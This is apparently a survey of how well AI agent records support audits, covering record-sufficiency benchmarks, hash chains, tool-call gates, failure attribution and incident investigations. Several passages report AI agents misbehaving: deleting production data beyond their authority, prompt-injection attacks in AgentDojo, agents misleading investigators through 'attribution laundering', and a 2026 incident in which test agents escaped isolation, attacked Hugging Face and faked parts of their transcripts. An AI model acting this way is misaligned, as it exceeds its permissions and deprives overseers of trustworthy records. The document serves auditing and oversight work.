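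A method can avoid overclaims by never approving a record, so the benchmark also counts underclaims, which are sufficient records that a method rejects. Always answering "insufficient" rejects all eight sufficient records. The property-level scorer rejects none of them, so its verdicts on whole records are perfect. The document checklist and the format validators also give perfect verdicts on whole records, even though they don't consider the auditor's question.

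Solozobov warns that a checklist or validator could approve a tidy record that lacks the policy. This could happen with record A, but it never happened in the 56 degraded cases, which is a problem for the argument behind the benchmark. The results are good evidence against relying on the mere presence of a trace, but they don't establish that scoring each property gives better verdicts than strictly checking the record's format. Testing that would require records that pass every format check but lack one crucial fact.

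The property-level scorer was much worse at finding what was missing. It made 512 judgements, one for each of eight properties in 64 cases, and got 288 right, or 56.25%. The paper's measure reduces each judgement to sufficient or insufficient, so random guessing would get 50% right on average. The scorer reached 75% on the identity of the actor, but the label there was "complete" in 48 of the 64 cases, so answering "sufficient" every time would have done just as well. It was right only 25% of the time on what the agent was allowed to do.

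The loan auditor could learn from the scorer that a record was insufficient, but the scorer would often identify the wrong gap. Its lack of overclaims is also less impressive because it answers "insufficient" by default when it finds no clear match. The paper describes this setting as "no overclaim by construction".

### Does it matter that one person wrote the test?

Solozobov devised the underlying model and wrote the cases, the rules that label them and the scorer. An author in that position can easily build a test around the strengths of their own method without meaning to. The paper reports perfect agreement between two rounds of labelling, but a program applied the same rules both times, so the agreement shows only that the program is consistent. Two people might well disagree about whether a partly documented approval is sufficient.

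In the benchmark's favour, the cases, rules and code are public, and Solozobov fixed the labelling rules and the simple methods before compiling the results. Someone rigging a test for their own scorer would also probably have produced an accuracy higher than 56.25%.

Authorship matters less for the main finding than it might seem, because anyone can follow the logic. If a program deletes the policy from a record but leaves the trace, a rule that looks only for a trace will approve the record. This also made the outcome nearly certain before the test began. The benchmark clearly demonstrates the container fallacy, but it provides no evidence of how often people commit it. No human auditor or language model judged the cases.

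The 64 cases are also less varied than they appear. Within each condition, every simple rule overclaimed on either all eight kinds of record or none, and the property-level scorer averaged exactly 56.25% on each kind. The kind of record made no visible difference, so the benchmark provides little more information than eight cases would. Solozobov plans to add real traces from companies that agree to share them and scorers written by other people, either of which would make the results more persuasive.

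### Short lists of questions

A simpler test uses a handful of questions and counts the answers. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, describes software that chooses between several ways of carrying out a request, rules out the ones that break a policy, and stores an account of the choice. Chernov compared this account with the log of an admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects one proposed change to a computer system at a time. The auditor had to answer from the record alone:

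| Question | Brain API record | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Was the request admitted? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option served it? | Yes | No |
| What else was considered? | Yes | No |
| Why was each rejected option rejected? | Yes | Yes |
| Was there an option that complied with policy? | Yes | No |
| Can someone derive the decision again and check it? | Yes | No |

On average, the Brain API record contained answers to 6.0 of the six questions and the admission log to 2.0. Chernov took the policies and test cases from an independent library, which avoids one problem with DEMM-Bench. But Chernov wrote the questions, and several concern a choice between options. An admission controller evaluates only one proposal, so its log loses points on those questions because there was no such choice to record. The four-point gap reflects the difference between the two kinds of software more than how well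 either keeps records.

The last question is the most demanding. Chernov could rederive all ten decisions by taking the highest-ranked option that the record listed as having passed the policies. This check is useful for finding inconsistencies, but it relies on the recorded rankings and policy results. If the software had applied a policy wrongly, the check would reproduce the mistake and still pass.

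None of the six questions covers which version of a policy applied. In the one record that Chernov breaks down, the version appears only in the text explaining why an option was rejected, and there is no snapshot of the surrounding circumstances. If every option had passed, the record would apparently not show the version at all. The Brain API record can therefore get full marks and still give an auditor the same problem that the auditor of the refused loan had with record A.

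The score depends heavily on who writes the questions. A lender testing its own records will tend to think of questions its engineers already know how to answer. It would do better to take questions from past complaints, or let a consumer organisation write some, before anyone decides what the record should contain.

### When the score only checks for fields

A test can also include the right questions and accept anything as an answer. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes three measures for robots that make decisions several times a second:

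- **Evidence traceability** is the share of the factors behind a decision that have a documented link to a sensor reading.
- **Temporal continuity** is 1 minus the share of the time for which the log has gaps.
- **Decision reconstructability** is 1 if the log contains the action, the alternatives and a rationale, and 0 if any of them is missing.

Traceability is a good idea for other systems too. For the loan agent, it would require a link from "recent missed payments" to an entry in the credit file. Record B has this link, but record A does not. Reconstructability measures much less than its name suggests. Temel introduces it as a measure of whether an independent engineer could determine what the robot did and why, but the formula only checks that three fields are present, so a loan log with the entries "declined", "could have approved" and "policy" would score 1.

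Temel simulated a warehouse robot for 500 decision cycles, in situations such as a worker stepping into its path. The scores were 98.6% for traceability, 99.0% for continuity and 98.1% for reconstructability. The simulation deliberately cut off the rationale in 2% of cycles and failed to generate part of the explanation in 2.5%, so the scores largely reflect failure rates that Temel built into it. Temel didn't run the other explanation methods used for comparison, and their far lower scores are based on estimates of what they could do.

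The reconstructability figure also has an arithmetic problem. Temel reports that 23 of the 500 decisions were not fully reconstructable, which would make the score 95.4%. The published formula gives each cycle a score of 0 or 1, so the average over 100 cycles has to be a whole percentage. One of the five situations scored 96.6% over 100 cycles, so the software must have calculated something else.

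Temel notes that the study did not establish whether investigators would find the reconstructions useful. The whole field lacks this kind of evidence. Li and Goel (2024), in *Operationalizing AI Auditability Measures*, described earlier measures of audit success as conjectures with no concrete evidence that they work. They proposed a survey of practitioners and an experiment to test whether building such measures into an AI system makes audits more feasible, effective and efficient. The newer scores need a similar experiment, in which researchers give auditors high-scoring and low-scoring records of the same decisions and count how many questions the auditors answer correctly with each.

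## What does digital forensics require before an incident?

Auditors question a decision after it is made, when it is too late for the lender to record more about it. Digital forensics, the recovery and analysis of computer evidence for investigations, has long had the same problem with break-ins and fraud. The field's solution is forensic readiness, which means preparing evidence before an incident.

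*Forensic Readiness* (Tan, 2001) set two aims: to maximise an organisation's ability to collect credible evidence, and to minimise the cost of an investigation. The aims compete because, as Tan wrote, "what is not logged is lost", but logging everything can end in "an unmanageable mess".

The figures for investigation time came from a contest that Tan helped to judge. The Honeynet Project, which sets up computers for intruders to attack and studies what they do, gave 13 participants copies of the disk from a compromised machine and asked them to report what had happened. The intruders had spent about two hours on the machine. The participants needed 40 hours on average to investigate, with individual times ranging from a few hours to more than 80. Tan estimated that one good lead, such as the time of an intrusion alarm, could halve an 80-hour search. Similarly, a policy's version number could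 shorten an auditor's search for why a loan was refused.

### Ten steps, starting from the dispute

Robert Rowlingson turned these aims into a procedure in *A Ten Step Process for Forensic Readiness* (2004). In short, an organisation should:

1. define the situations in which it would need digital evidence;
2. identify the sources of evidence it has;
3. decide which evidence to collect;
4. set up a secure and lawful way to gather it;
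5. adopt a policy for storing and handling it;
6. aim its monitoring at major incidents;
7. specify when an incident calls for a formal investigation;
8. train staff in their part in handling evidence;
9. document the case, with its evidence and its impact;
10. have lawyers review the case before acting on it.

The first three steps apply to AI almost unchanged, and their order is their most useful feature. The lender starts with a likely dispute, such as an applicant objecting to a refusal. It then lists the sources of relevant evidence: the agent, the document system that supplied the policy, the approval software, the credit agency, and perhaps an outside vendor that runs the model. It decides what to keep only after that. A developer who starts with whatever the tracing software captures will probably end up with record A.

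Steps 5 and 7 affect whether the evidence still exists when someone asks for it. Once an objection arrives, somebody needs the authority to stop routine deletion, including of old policies. Training should also warn employees not to file an agent's later explanation of a decision as evidence.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2015) adopted a similar order in ISO/IEC 27043, its standard on investigating incidents, which it confirmed in 2020. The readiness processes begin with defining scenarios and identifying possible evidence, continue with planning and system design, and end with assessing what the organisation put in place. Under the standard's principle of repeatability, two similarly skilled investigators working in similar conditions should get the same result. This would be easy to test on AI records by giving two auditors the same record and comparing their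 findings. Agreement wouldn't prove them right, because two auditors with record A could both assume that 620 was the threshold in force.

Some researchers want developers to build readiness into software from the start. *Risk-Oriented Design Approach For Forensic-Ready Software Systems* (2021) derives a system's evidence requirements from its security risks and marks possible sources of evidence on a diagram of the business process. For the loan process, someone would have to mark what evidence the step "read policy" leaves, and might notice the missing version before anyone wrote code. The paper demonstrates the method on a single scenario, which shows that developers can follow it but not that it helps investigators. It isn't clear how many organisations work this way. *Are You Ready?* (2017) surveyed organisations on whether they consider forensic requirements during development, and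 reported that no earlier research had examined this.

### Scoring preparation and scoring results

Maturity models rate organisations on a scale from improvised responses to routine, continually improved ones. An assessor looks for things like a written evidence policy, a list of log sources, trained staff and a named person in charge. A lender could have all of these and still keep records like A, because the models measure paperwork, or at best preparation. Researchers usually validate these models by consulting experts, as Elyas, Ahmad and colleagues (2015) did with expert panels in *Digital Forensic Readiness*. This can show that a framework looks sensible to people who know the field, but not that organisations with higher scores get better answers from their evidence.

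Mock investigations measure results by staging an incident, giving investigators the evidence, and recording what they conclude and how long they take. The Honeynet contest came close to this, with a real break-in. But it didn't compare a prepared network with an unprepared one, so it measured the effort of investigating without showing how much readiness saves. Tan's estimate that readiness halves the search time is based on experience.

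Eoghan Casey proposed a different kind of score in *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence* (2002). It rates the evidence behind one particular conclusion:

| Level | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Contradicts known facts | Incorrect |
| C1 | Highly questionable | Highly uncertain |
| C2 | One source without protection against tampering | Somewhat uncertain |
| C3 | Harder to tamper with, but too thin for a firm conclusion or with unexplained inconsistencies | Possible |
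| C4 | Protected against tampering, or several independent unprotected sources that agree | Probable |
| C5 | Several independent, protected sources that agree, with small uncertainties | Almost certain |
| C6 | Tamper-proof and unquestionable | Certain |

If the agent's unprotected trace is the only evidence that it read a policy file, that conclusion is rated C2. The rating rises to C4 if the document system independently logged sending the same file.

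Casey's scale is more useful than a maturity level for a single disputed decision, because a lender can't improve its score by writing another policy. But the scale rates how well the evidence supports a conclusion, not whether the conclusion is true. It has no error rates, so it doesn't show how often a C4 conclusion is wrong, and two experts may well choose different levels. C4 also covers both tamper protection, which can reveal that someone changed an entry, and a second source, which can reveal that an entry is missing.

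### Hash chains and signatures

Evidence integrity is assurance that nobody has altered a record since the system wrote it. The usual tools depend on a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, a slightly different text produces a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same fingerprint.

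Suppose the loan agent's log has three entries: it opened the policy, read the score of 612, and declined. The logging software links them as follows:

1. It hashes the first entry together with a fixed starting value.
2. It hashes the second entry together with the first hash.
3. It hashes the third entry together with the second hash.

In symbols,

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where eᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. If someone later changes 612 to 602, the second hash no longer fits its entry. An auditor who recalculates the chain will notice.

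Someone who controls the whole log can get around this by changing the entry and recalculating every later hash. To prevent that, the lender can regularly give the latest hash, called a checkpoint, to an outside party. The chain also doesn't reveal that its last entry is missing if no outside party holds a checkpoint covering it, because the remaining two entries still form a valid chain.

A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for the log. The lender signs the latest hash with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this data.

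*Auditable Agents* grades records on four levels of integrity:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0: none | Anyone with access can change entries without detection |
| 1: append-only | The system doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder entries, but no hashes connect them |
| 2: hash-chained | Changing an entry breaks the links after it |
| 3: signed | Outsiders can check the entries without relying on the original system |

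Few agent systems reach the upper levels. Only two of the approaches that *Auditable Agents* surveyed had records with tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. The scale leaves out who holds the keys and checkpoints, which can matter more than the level. A lender with its own signing key could rewrite a level 3 log and sign it again. But if a regulator held last month's checkpoint, the lender couldn't secretly rewrite the entries that checkpoint covers, even in a level 2 log.

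### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* uses an invented case to explain why a log with perfect integrity can still be incomplete. In the case, a firm whose agent emails documents claims that "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't check this claim because it doesn't specify a policy, a period or the records that would settle it. The paper narrows the claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. The narrower claim is that a signed-in person approved each one beforehand, in a grant that lists the recipient and the attachment's hash.

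The records come from three writers. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway records deliveries. An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on the claim:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one email broke the policy.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant email and that each one complied.
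- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds, and the auditor identifies the missing record.

The agent's log is hash-chained and signed, and it passes verification. It lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account.

| Email | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | The server holds a matching grant, approved three seconds before sending, and the gateway delivered the same attachment | Complied |
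| Second | The user clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the server holds no grant | Broke the policy, if the server's log is complete |
| Third | The agent's log mentions no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
| Fourth | The gateway delivered it, but neither the agent's log nor the server's mentions it | Undecidable |

The second email alone contradicts the claim. The auditor can't yet blame the agent for the fourth, though it may look worse. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor could settle this if the gateway recorded which program sent each message. The mismatch is an unexplained inconsistency, so it would probably lower a conclusion based on the signed log from C4 to C3 on Casey's scale.

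The general argument is a short proof that, like diagnosability, depends on two histories that leave the same record. In one version of March, the agent sent three emails with valid grants. In the other, it also sent a fourth without a grant and left it out of its log. The two logs are identical, including their hashes and signatures. An auditor who reads only the log would be wrong about the second version if they answered "supported" and wrong about the first if they answered "contradicted", so the only safe answer is "undecidable", however strong the cryptography.

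A claim that no violation occurred is much easier to contradict than to support, because one authenticated violation contradicts it, while supporting it takes a record that would have shown any violation. Financial auditors already test the two separately. They check whether the recorded transactions happened (occurrence) and whether all transactions were recorded (completeness).

The proof assumes that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them, and that the independent writers are accurate. The email case is only a teaching example. The paper also counts another team in the same firm as an independent writer. That may satisfy the firm's management, but an applicant in a dispute with a lender has good reason to want a record from outside the lender, such as the credit agency's log of enquiries.

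### Records that the agent's software does not write

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the same distinction on running agents. An agent's harness is the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, and it usually writes the record. The researchers added a hash chain to the record of one harness, aider, and then made the harness write false records. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model never produced in another 14, but the chain still verified in all 28.

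Records can lose entries without sabotage. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, unmodified. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, 19 of 28 records in one set of runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, though each of those 19 still read as a complete and orderly account.

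They found these gaps because they kept a second record, a ledger of what passed between the harness and the model. To test it, they changed one item in each of 66 records and compared the records with the ledger, using rules they had fixed before the runs. The comparison detected 64 of the changes and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. This is strong evidence that a separately written record helps, at least in a controlled environment where all traffic passes through one point. An agent that works across several companies' software would need more than one such ledger.

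Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. As early as 2001, Tan argued that findings are stronger when several sources confirm them, and recommended collecting logs from firewalls and routers as well as from the compromised machine. Tan also recommended sending copies of logs to a central server, which protects entries from later changes but can't supply any that the original machine never wrote.

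### Refusing to act without a record

Another approach is to make recording a condition of acting. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a gate that an agent must ask for permission before each tool call. The gate checks the call against a policy, adds its decision to a hash chain in a database, and answers only after the database has saved the entry to disk. If it can't save the entry, it returns an error, and an agent set to "fail closed" doesn't make the call.

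Shaw broke the system in 13 ways, including killing the database, freezing it and filling its storage. Shaw ran each fault five times and did five more runs without a fault. A separate program then compared every request with the chain. Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, and each of those decisions was in the chain exactly once. Shaw also checked that the comparison could detect a loss, by changing a setting so that the database confirmed entries before saving them. Killing the database then destroyed the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each of five runs. The shortened chains still passed verification. Shaw tested a development version of the product, so the study is also an example of how a company could check forensic readiness before release.

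The chain records decisions rather than actions, so an auditor who finds "allowed" in it can't conclude that the agent made the call. The chain included 287 decisions that never reached the client and another 4,548 that arrived more than two seconds after the request, when the product's standard client would have stopped waiting.

At low load, saving the entry took 12.9 of the 28.6 milliseconds that the server spent on a decision, or about 45%. The gate could handle a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer organisation while answering 99% of requests within half a second. At that rate, a million loan applications with ten tool calls each would take about two days, so capacity is unlikely to be a problem for a lender, but the gate's dependence on the database might be. When Shaw added a delay of 50 milliseconds in each direction between the gate and the database, the gate handled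 only about one decision per second. While the database was down, agents set to fail closed could do nothing. By default, the product lets the call go ahead and notes the gap, so a company that wants the guarantee has to turn on the fail-closed setting.

Waiting for the disk slows some designs much more than others. Shaw cites another prototype that handled 27,193 requests per second when it held entries in memory and about 242 when it saved each one to disk first. In Shaw's own system, skipping the wait made almost no difference to the usable rate, because other steps took longer. All of Shaw's figures come from one laptop, and Shaw wrote both the gate and the program that checked it. The faults tested didn't include power cuts or a dishonest operator, and an applicant might worry about a dishonest operator.

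*Auditable Agents* reports less overhead for Aegis, a gate that also checks tool calls in advance and writes signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median overhead was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls had an overhead of 23.1 milliseconds or less. That is negligible next to the 1 to 30 seconds that a language model typically takes to respond. The measurement covers reading the call, sending it to the gate, classifying it and applying the policy, but not waiting for the record to reach the disk, so a guarantee like Shaw's may add more delay. The system in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* also blocks an action unless every applicable check succeeds, but the paper's measurements cover only the core of the policy engine.

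### HANSARD and the limits on a finding

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) makes the harsher assumption that agents may try to mislead a later investigation and that part of the logging software may help them. Its design places recorders, called witnesses, at the five points where an agent calls a model, calls a tool, messages another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. Each witness numbers its entries, so a jump from 41 to 43 shows that one is missing. This works only for channels that have a witness.

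Before the system starts work, its operator seals and publishes a readiness profile. The profile lists which channels have witnesses, which known channels don't, and how long the operator will keep the evidence. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that the operator never planned to collect from evidence that has gone missing. The preparation also limits what anyone may conclude later:

| Tier | Evidence | Strongest finding allowed | Preparation needed |
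|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story based on the trace | A hypothesis | None |
| E1 | A sealed trace from one witness, with proof that it is intact and complete | What the system recorded | Witnesses, data for reruns and declared thresholds |
| E2 | E1, plus reruns with an event or agent removed | What caused the harm | The same as for E1 |
| E3 | E2, plus independent witnesses under separate control | Who was responsible | Standing agreements between the organisations |

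In the loan case, evidence at E1 could establish that the agent applied an outdated threshold of 620 when the policy in force said 610. It would not establish that the outdated threshold caused the refusal, because the agent might have refused the loan anyway over the missed payments. The tiers separate these two findings, which a hurried auditor might confuse.

HANSARD also addresses cases in which several agents share a harmful task so that none of them seems decisive, which Sardianos and colleagues call attribution laundering. Let v(S) be the amount by which removing a group of agents S lowers the probability of the harm, as estimated from reruns. For the full set of agents A, the measure is

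ρ = (v(A) − Σ v({a})) / v(A),

where the sum runs over the agents one at a time, and v(A) must be above zero. Suppose either of two agents could have approved a fraudulent payment alone. Removing one changes nothing, but removing both prevents the payment, so ρ = (1 − 0 − 0) / 1 = 1. If the payment needed both agents, removing either would have prevented it, and ρ = (1 − 1 − 1) / 1 = −1. A value near 1 therefore indicates that the agents caused the harm in combination, even though each could point out that it would have happened without them.

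An auditor could sensibly adopt the tiers today, at least to limit what goes in a report. Nobody has tested whether they lead to fewer wrong findings. Sardianos and colleagues describe HANSARD as an architecture, not a system, and report no experiments. They don't know how much overhead witnesses at all five points would add to a busy system, or which values of ρ should count as suspicious. Duplicate agents that companies run for reliability could also set off the live warning for laundering when nobody has done anything wrong.

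## Can an investigator reach supported findings from the record alone?

One way to test this is to give the record to an investigator who did not build the system. The investigator answers a fixed list of questions from the record alone, and may answer "cannot be determined". The organisers seal a full account of what happened and open it only when they score the answers.

An ordinary marking scheme can reward guessing. Suppose two investigators get record A, the 40-megabyte trace of the refused loan, and have to say whether 620 was the threshold in force. Record A doesn't identify the policy version, so they can't determine this from the record. One answers yes and the other answers "cannot be determined". The sealed account shows that 620 was in force, so the investigator who guessed yes gets the point.

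The organisers therefore need two answer keys, one for what happened and one for what the record establishes. A supported finding is a conclusion that the evidence shown to the investigator establishes. A justified abstention is an answer of "cannot be determined" when that evidence does not settle the question. An investigator earns credit for a justified abstention but not for a lucky guess that the evidence does not support.

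### Citations that need a lookup table

Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, ran a test of this kind with AI models as the investigators. The records came from AgentDojo, a test environment in which AI agents run errands at a simulated bank, sometimes while an attacker's instructions sit in the documents they read. Yun and colleagues took 96 saved runs, half of them with an attempted attack, and found 64 that suited their questions. In each, a fixed rule picked one action and one piece of text in it, such as the account number that a payment went to. The readers had to answer three questions:

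1. Does this text appear in the user's own request?
2. Which earlier records contain it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite as the basis for its action?

The agents cited their sources with short labels such as "in-3", and a separate table listed which record each label referred to. Without that table, an investigator could not tell from a label which record an agent had cited.

In symbols, let H be the set of earlier records that contain the text, B the labels that the agent cited, and m(b) the record that label b refers to. The answer to the citation question is

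J = H ∩ {m(b) : b ∈ B},

meaning the records that both contain the text and appear among the agent's citations. An investigator without the table doesn't know m.

In one case, an agent read a bill that contained the recipient's account number, sent money to that account, and cited in-3. Yun and colleagues prepared one packet of evidence with the log of tool calls and the agent's own description of its action. A second packet added the table, which linked in-3 to the bill. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two AI readers, answered "the bill" both times. Without the table, this was a reasonable guess, since no other earlier record contained the number. But in-3 could have stood for another input, in which case the correct answer would have been that the agent cited no record containing the number.

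The study's four scores treat the two identical answers differently:

| Score | When an answer gets a 1 | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the full account | It matches what the complete record shows | 1 | 1 |
| Grounded correctness | It is exactly what the packet justifies, including a justified abstention | 0 | 1 |
| Supported definite finding | It is grounded and not an abstention | 0 | 1 |
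| Unsupported assertion | It asserts something that the packet cannot establish | 1 | 0 |

If Sonnet had abstained when it lacked the table, it would have scored 0, 1, 0 and 0.

The table of labels was necessary in 28 of the 64 cases. In the other 36, either the agent had left out the citation field, or the answer was an empty set whatever the labels meant. These are the results for the 28, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the other reader:

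| Reader | Packet | Justified abstentions | Supported findings | Unsupported assertions | Unsupported but right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No table | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Table | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna | No table | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Table | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

(Luna's results with the table add up to 26 because an answer can also be wrong by leaving something out or by abstaining needlessly.)

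Across all 64 cases, adding the table raised Sonnet's grounded answers from 26 to 49, but its agreement with the full account rose only from 46 to 49. An ordinary accuracy score measures only that agreement, so it would have missed most of the table's effect.

Comparing the readers with each other would not have helped much either. In 11 cases without the table, Sonnet and Luna gave the same correct answer, but neither could support it.

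An earlier experiment on the same cases shows that a larger record can lead readers to overclaim. With only the log of tool calls, both readers correctly abstained on the citation question in all 64 cases. Yun and colleagues then added the agent's explanation and citations, but still not the table. Luna and Sonnet reached 31 and 21 supported findings, but they also made 27 and 28 unsupported assertions. The extra material didn't help them find the text in earlier records, which Sonnet could already do perfectly.

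Yun and colleagues also replaced labels like in-3 with random characters, in case the numbering encouraged guesses. Luna's unsupported assertions fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet's stayed at 26.

A short deterministic program, which matched text and looked up labels, got the same packets and made no errors. It abstained in exactly the 28 cases where it should have. The researchers had defined the questions as matching and lookup, which makes the perfect score less surprising. Still, many questions about a loan are of this kind, such as whether the cited policy version was on the list of policies in force. A lender has little reason to give these questions to a language model when both readers got 15 of 64 citation questions wrong even with the complete table.

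No human investigators took part, so the study doesn't show whether people would guess as readily. Both models answered with extended reasoning switched off and might have abstained more often with it on. The cases came from only 13 tasks at one simulated bank. With each task weighted equally, the table raised grounded answers by 32 percentage points for Sonnet and 14 for Luna, but the plausible range for Luna ran from almost zero to 30. Yun and colleagues removed the tables for the experiment, so the study doesn't show how often real systems lack them.

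Even a fully supported answer here establishes only what the agent cited, and the citation may have had no influence on the payment.

*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, similarly separates support from truth. An AI auditor checks whether the trace supports each claim in an agent's answer and, separately, whether the claim is true. A claim can therefore be verified as true but ungrounded in the trace.

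### Finding the step that went wrong

Other researchers have tested whether models can read the transcript of a failed run and identify the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems. People labelled each failure with the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

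In one example, the agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12. Another agent made the decisive error at step 16, when it compared the rankings and overlooked *Demon Slayer*. The failure became visible at step 19, when the agents answered five instead of six.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best recent scores. In its method, a model maps which steps used which earlier results, then follows suspicious steps backwards and forwards through the run. The paper compares this with asking the same model, GLM-5.2, to read everything and name a step.

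| Benchmark | Failures | Exact step, simple reading | Exact step, DeFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | 17.9% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, part of the text runs | 300 | 69.7% | 80.3% |

On Who&When, simple reading of the record came within three steps of the correct step 68.5% of the time, nearly as often as DeFA. That may be enough for an engineer looking for a bug, but an auditor who has to say who was responsible needs more precision, because the next step may belong to a different agent.

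Scores on Who&When Pro are higher, perhaps partly because of how its makers built it. According to *ReCast* (2026), they took successful runs, injected an error at one step, and kept only the runs that then failed. This gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause, which is a better sealed account than any human labeller could provide.

Injecting the errors also left clues to their location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 runs of one system in the benchmark, an agent that plays text games. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the injected error, because the later steps had been produced without any. Picking the last step with reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7% of the time, regardless of what the reasoning says. GPT-4.1, which read the whole transcript, found it 58.8% of the time.

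Small models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%. When they added ordinary reasoning after the error, those models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Models without such training lost at most 9 points, so this clue probably explains little of DeFA's 80.3%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing every method with rules that ignore the content, such as always naming the last step. That rule would have been right in 52.1% of runs in another system that Xu and Gao examined.

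*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much a fuller record helps. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from three agent systems, with each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. It also includes the task, the agents' settings and the design of the system. Chen and colleagues removed parts of this material and measured how well a model could still attribute the failures.

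| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |

Fuller traces nearly doubled the share of failures in which the model named the correct step, and the inputs contributed more to this gain than the metadata. Even with the full trace, the model named the wrong step in 70% of failures, and being able to rerun the system raised its accuracy only to 33%.

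Some of those errors may be reasonable disagreements. When experts first labelled the failures independently, their agreement on the decisive step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The answer also depends on a convention for assigning blame. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, Chen and colleagues blame the checker. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such cases as ambiguous and collects the views of several experts.

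These accuracy scores correspond to agreement with the full account, the measure on which Sonnet did well by guessing. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer couldn't reliably attribute the failure from the outputs the benchmark provides. A model gets no credit for reporting that the outputs are insufficient, but it will sometimes be right if it names a step anyway.

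### Two deletions seen from outside

Real incidents have no sealed account, and outsiders often have little of the record. Solozobov scored public reports of two incidents, the Replit deletion and Claude Code's wiping of the DataTalks.Club course platform. These reports contain enough to describe the destructive command that users said the agent ran, but they don't include the policy or the agent's limits. An investigator asked whether the agent exceeded its authority should therefore answer "cannot be determined".

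A user's account alone would rate only C2 on Casey's scale of certainty. The company's log could raise that rating if an outsider could get the log. Public databases of AI incidents seldom supply the missing evidence, because companies contribute voluntarily and usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning.

### What METR had to work with

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had the opposite problem. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, and many of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, describes what outsiders could learn about the incident from OpenAI's records. Two METR staff members and a researcher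 from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days in total at OpenAI.

The investigators had a copy of the agents' improvised message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the agents' written reasoning, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR writes that the removals didn't affect its conclusions, except where noted.

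At first, OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete the set was, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace them to transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those. A larger check by OpenAI suggested the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then provided a much broader set, selected with a simple search for the board's address.

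This check worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records, like the mail gateway and the agent's log in the email case. Nothing in the 285 transcripts indicated that they left out most of what happened.

The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them within the time and computing power available. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by asking its computer for the date. When METR hid known times and estimated them from neighbouring ones, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates fell within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to follow the attack from hour to hour, but not always to determine who did something first.

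| Question | METR's answer | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | About 1,200 used the board and 700 joined the attack | An AI model did most of the classifying |
| What did they want? | Mainly to learn how the test was scored | This relies heavily on the agents' messages and written reasoning |
| Did agents fake parts of their transcripts? | Yes, in at least 96 | Subtler fakes could have escaped notice |
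| Did they alter messages on the board? | Probably not | OpenAI copied the board after agents had gained administrator rights |
| Why did many agents stop at once on 12 July? | Unknown, though something external probably stopped them | METR did not examine how those transcripts ended |

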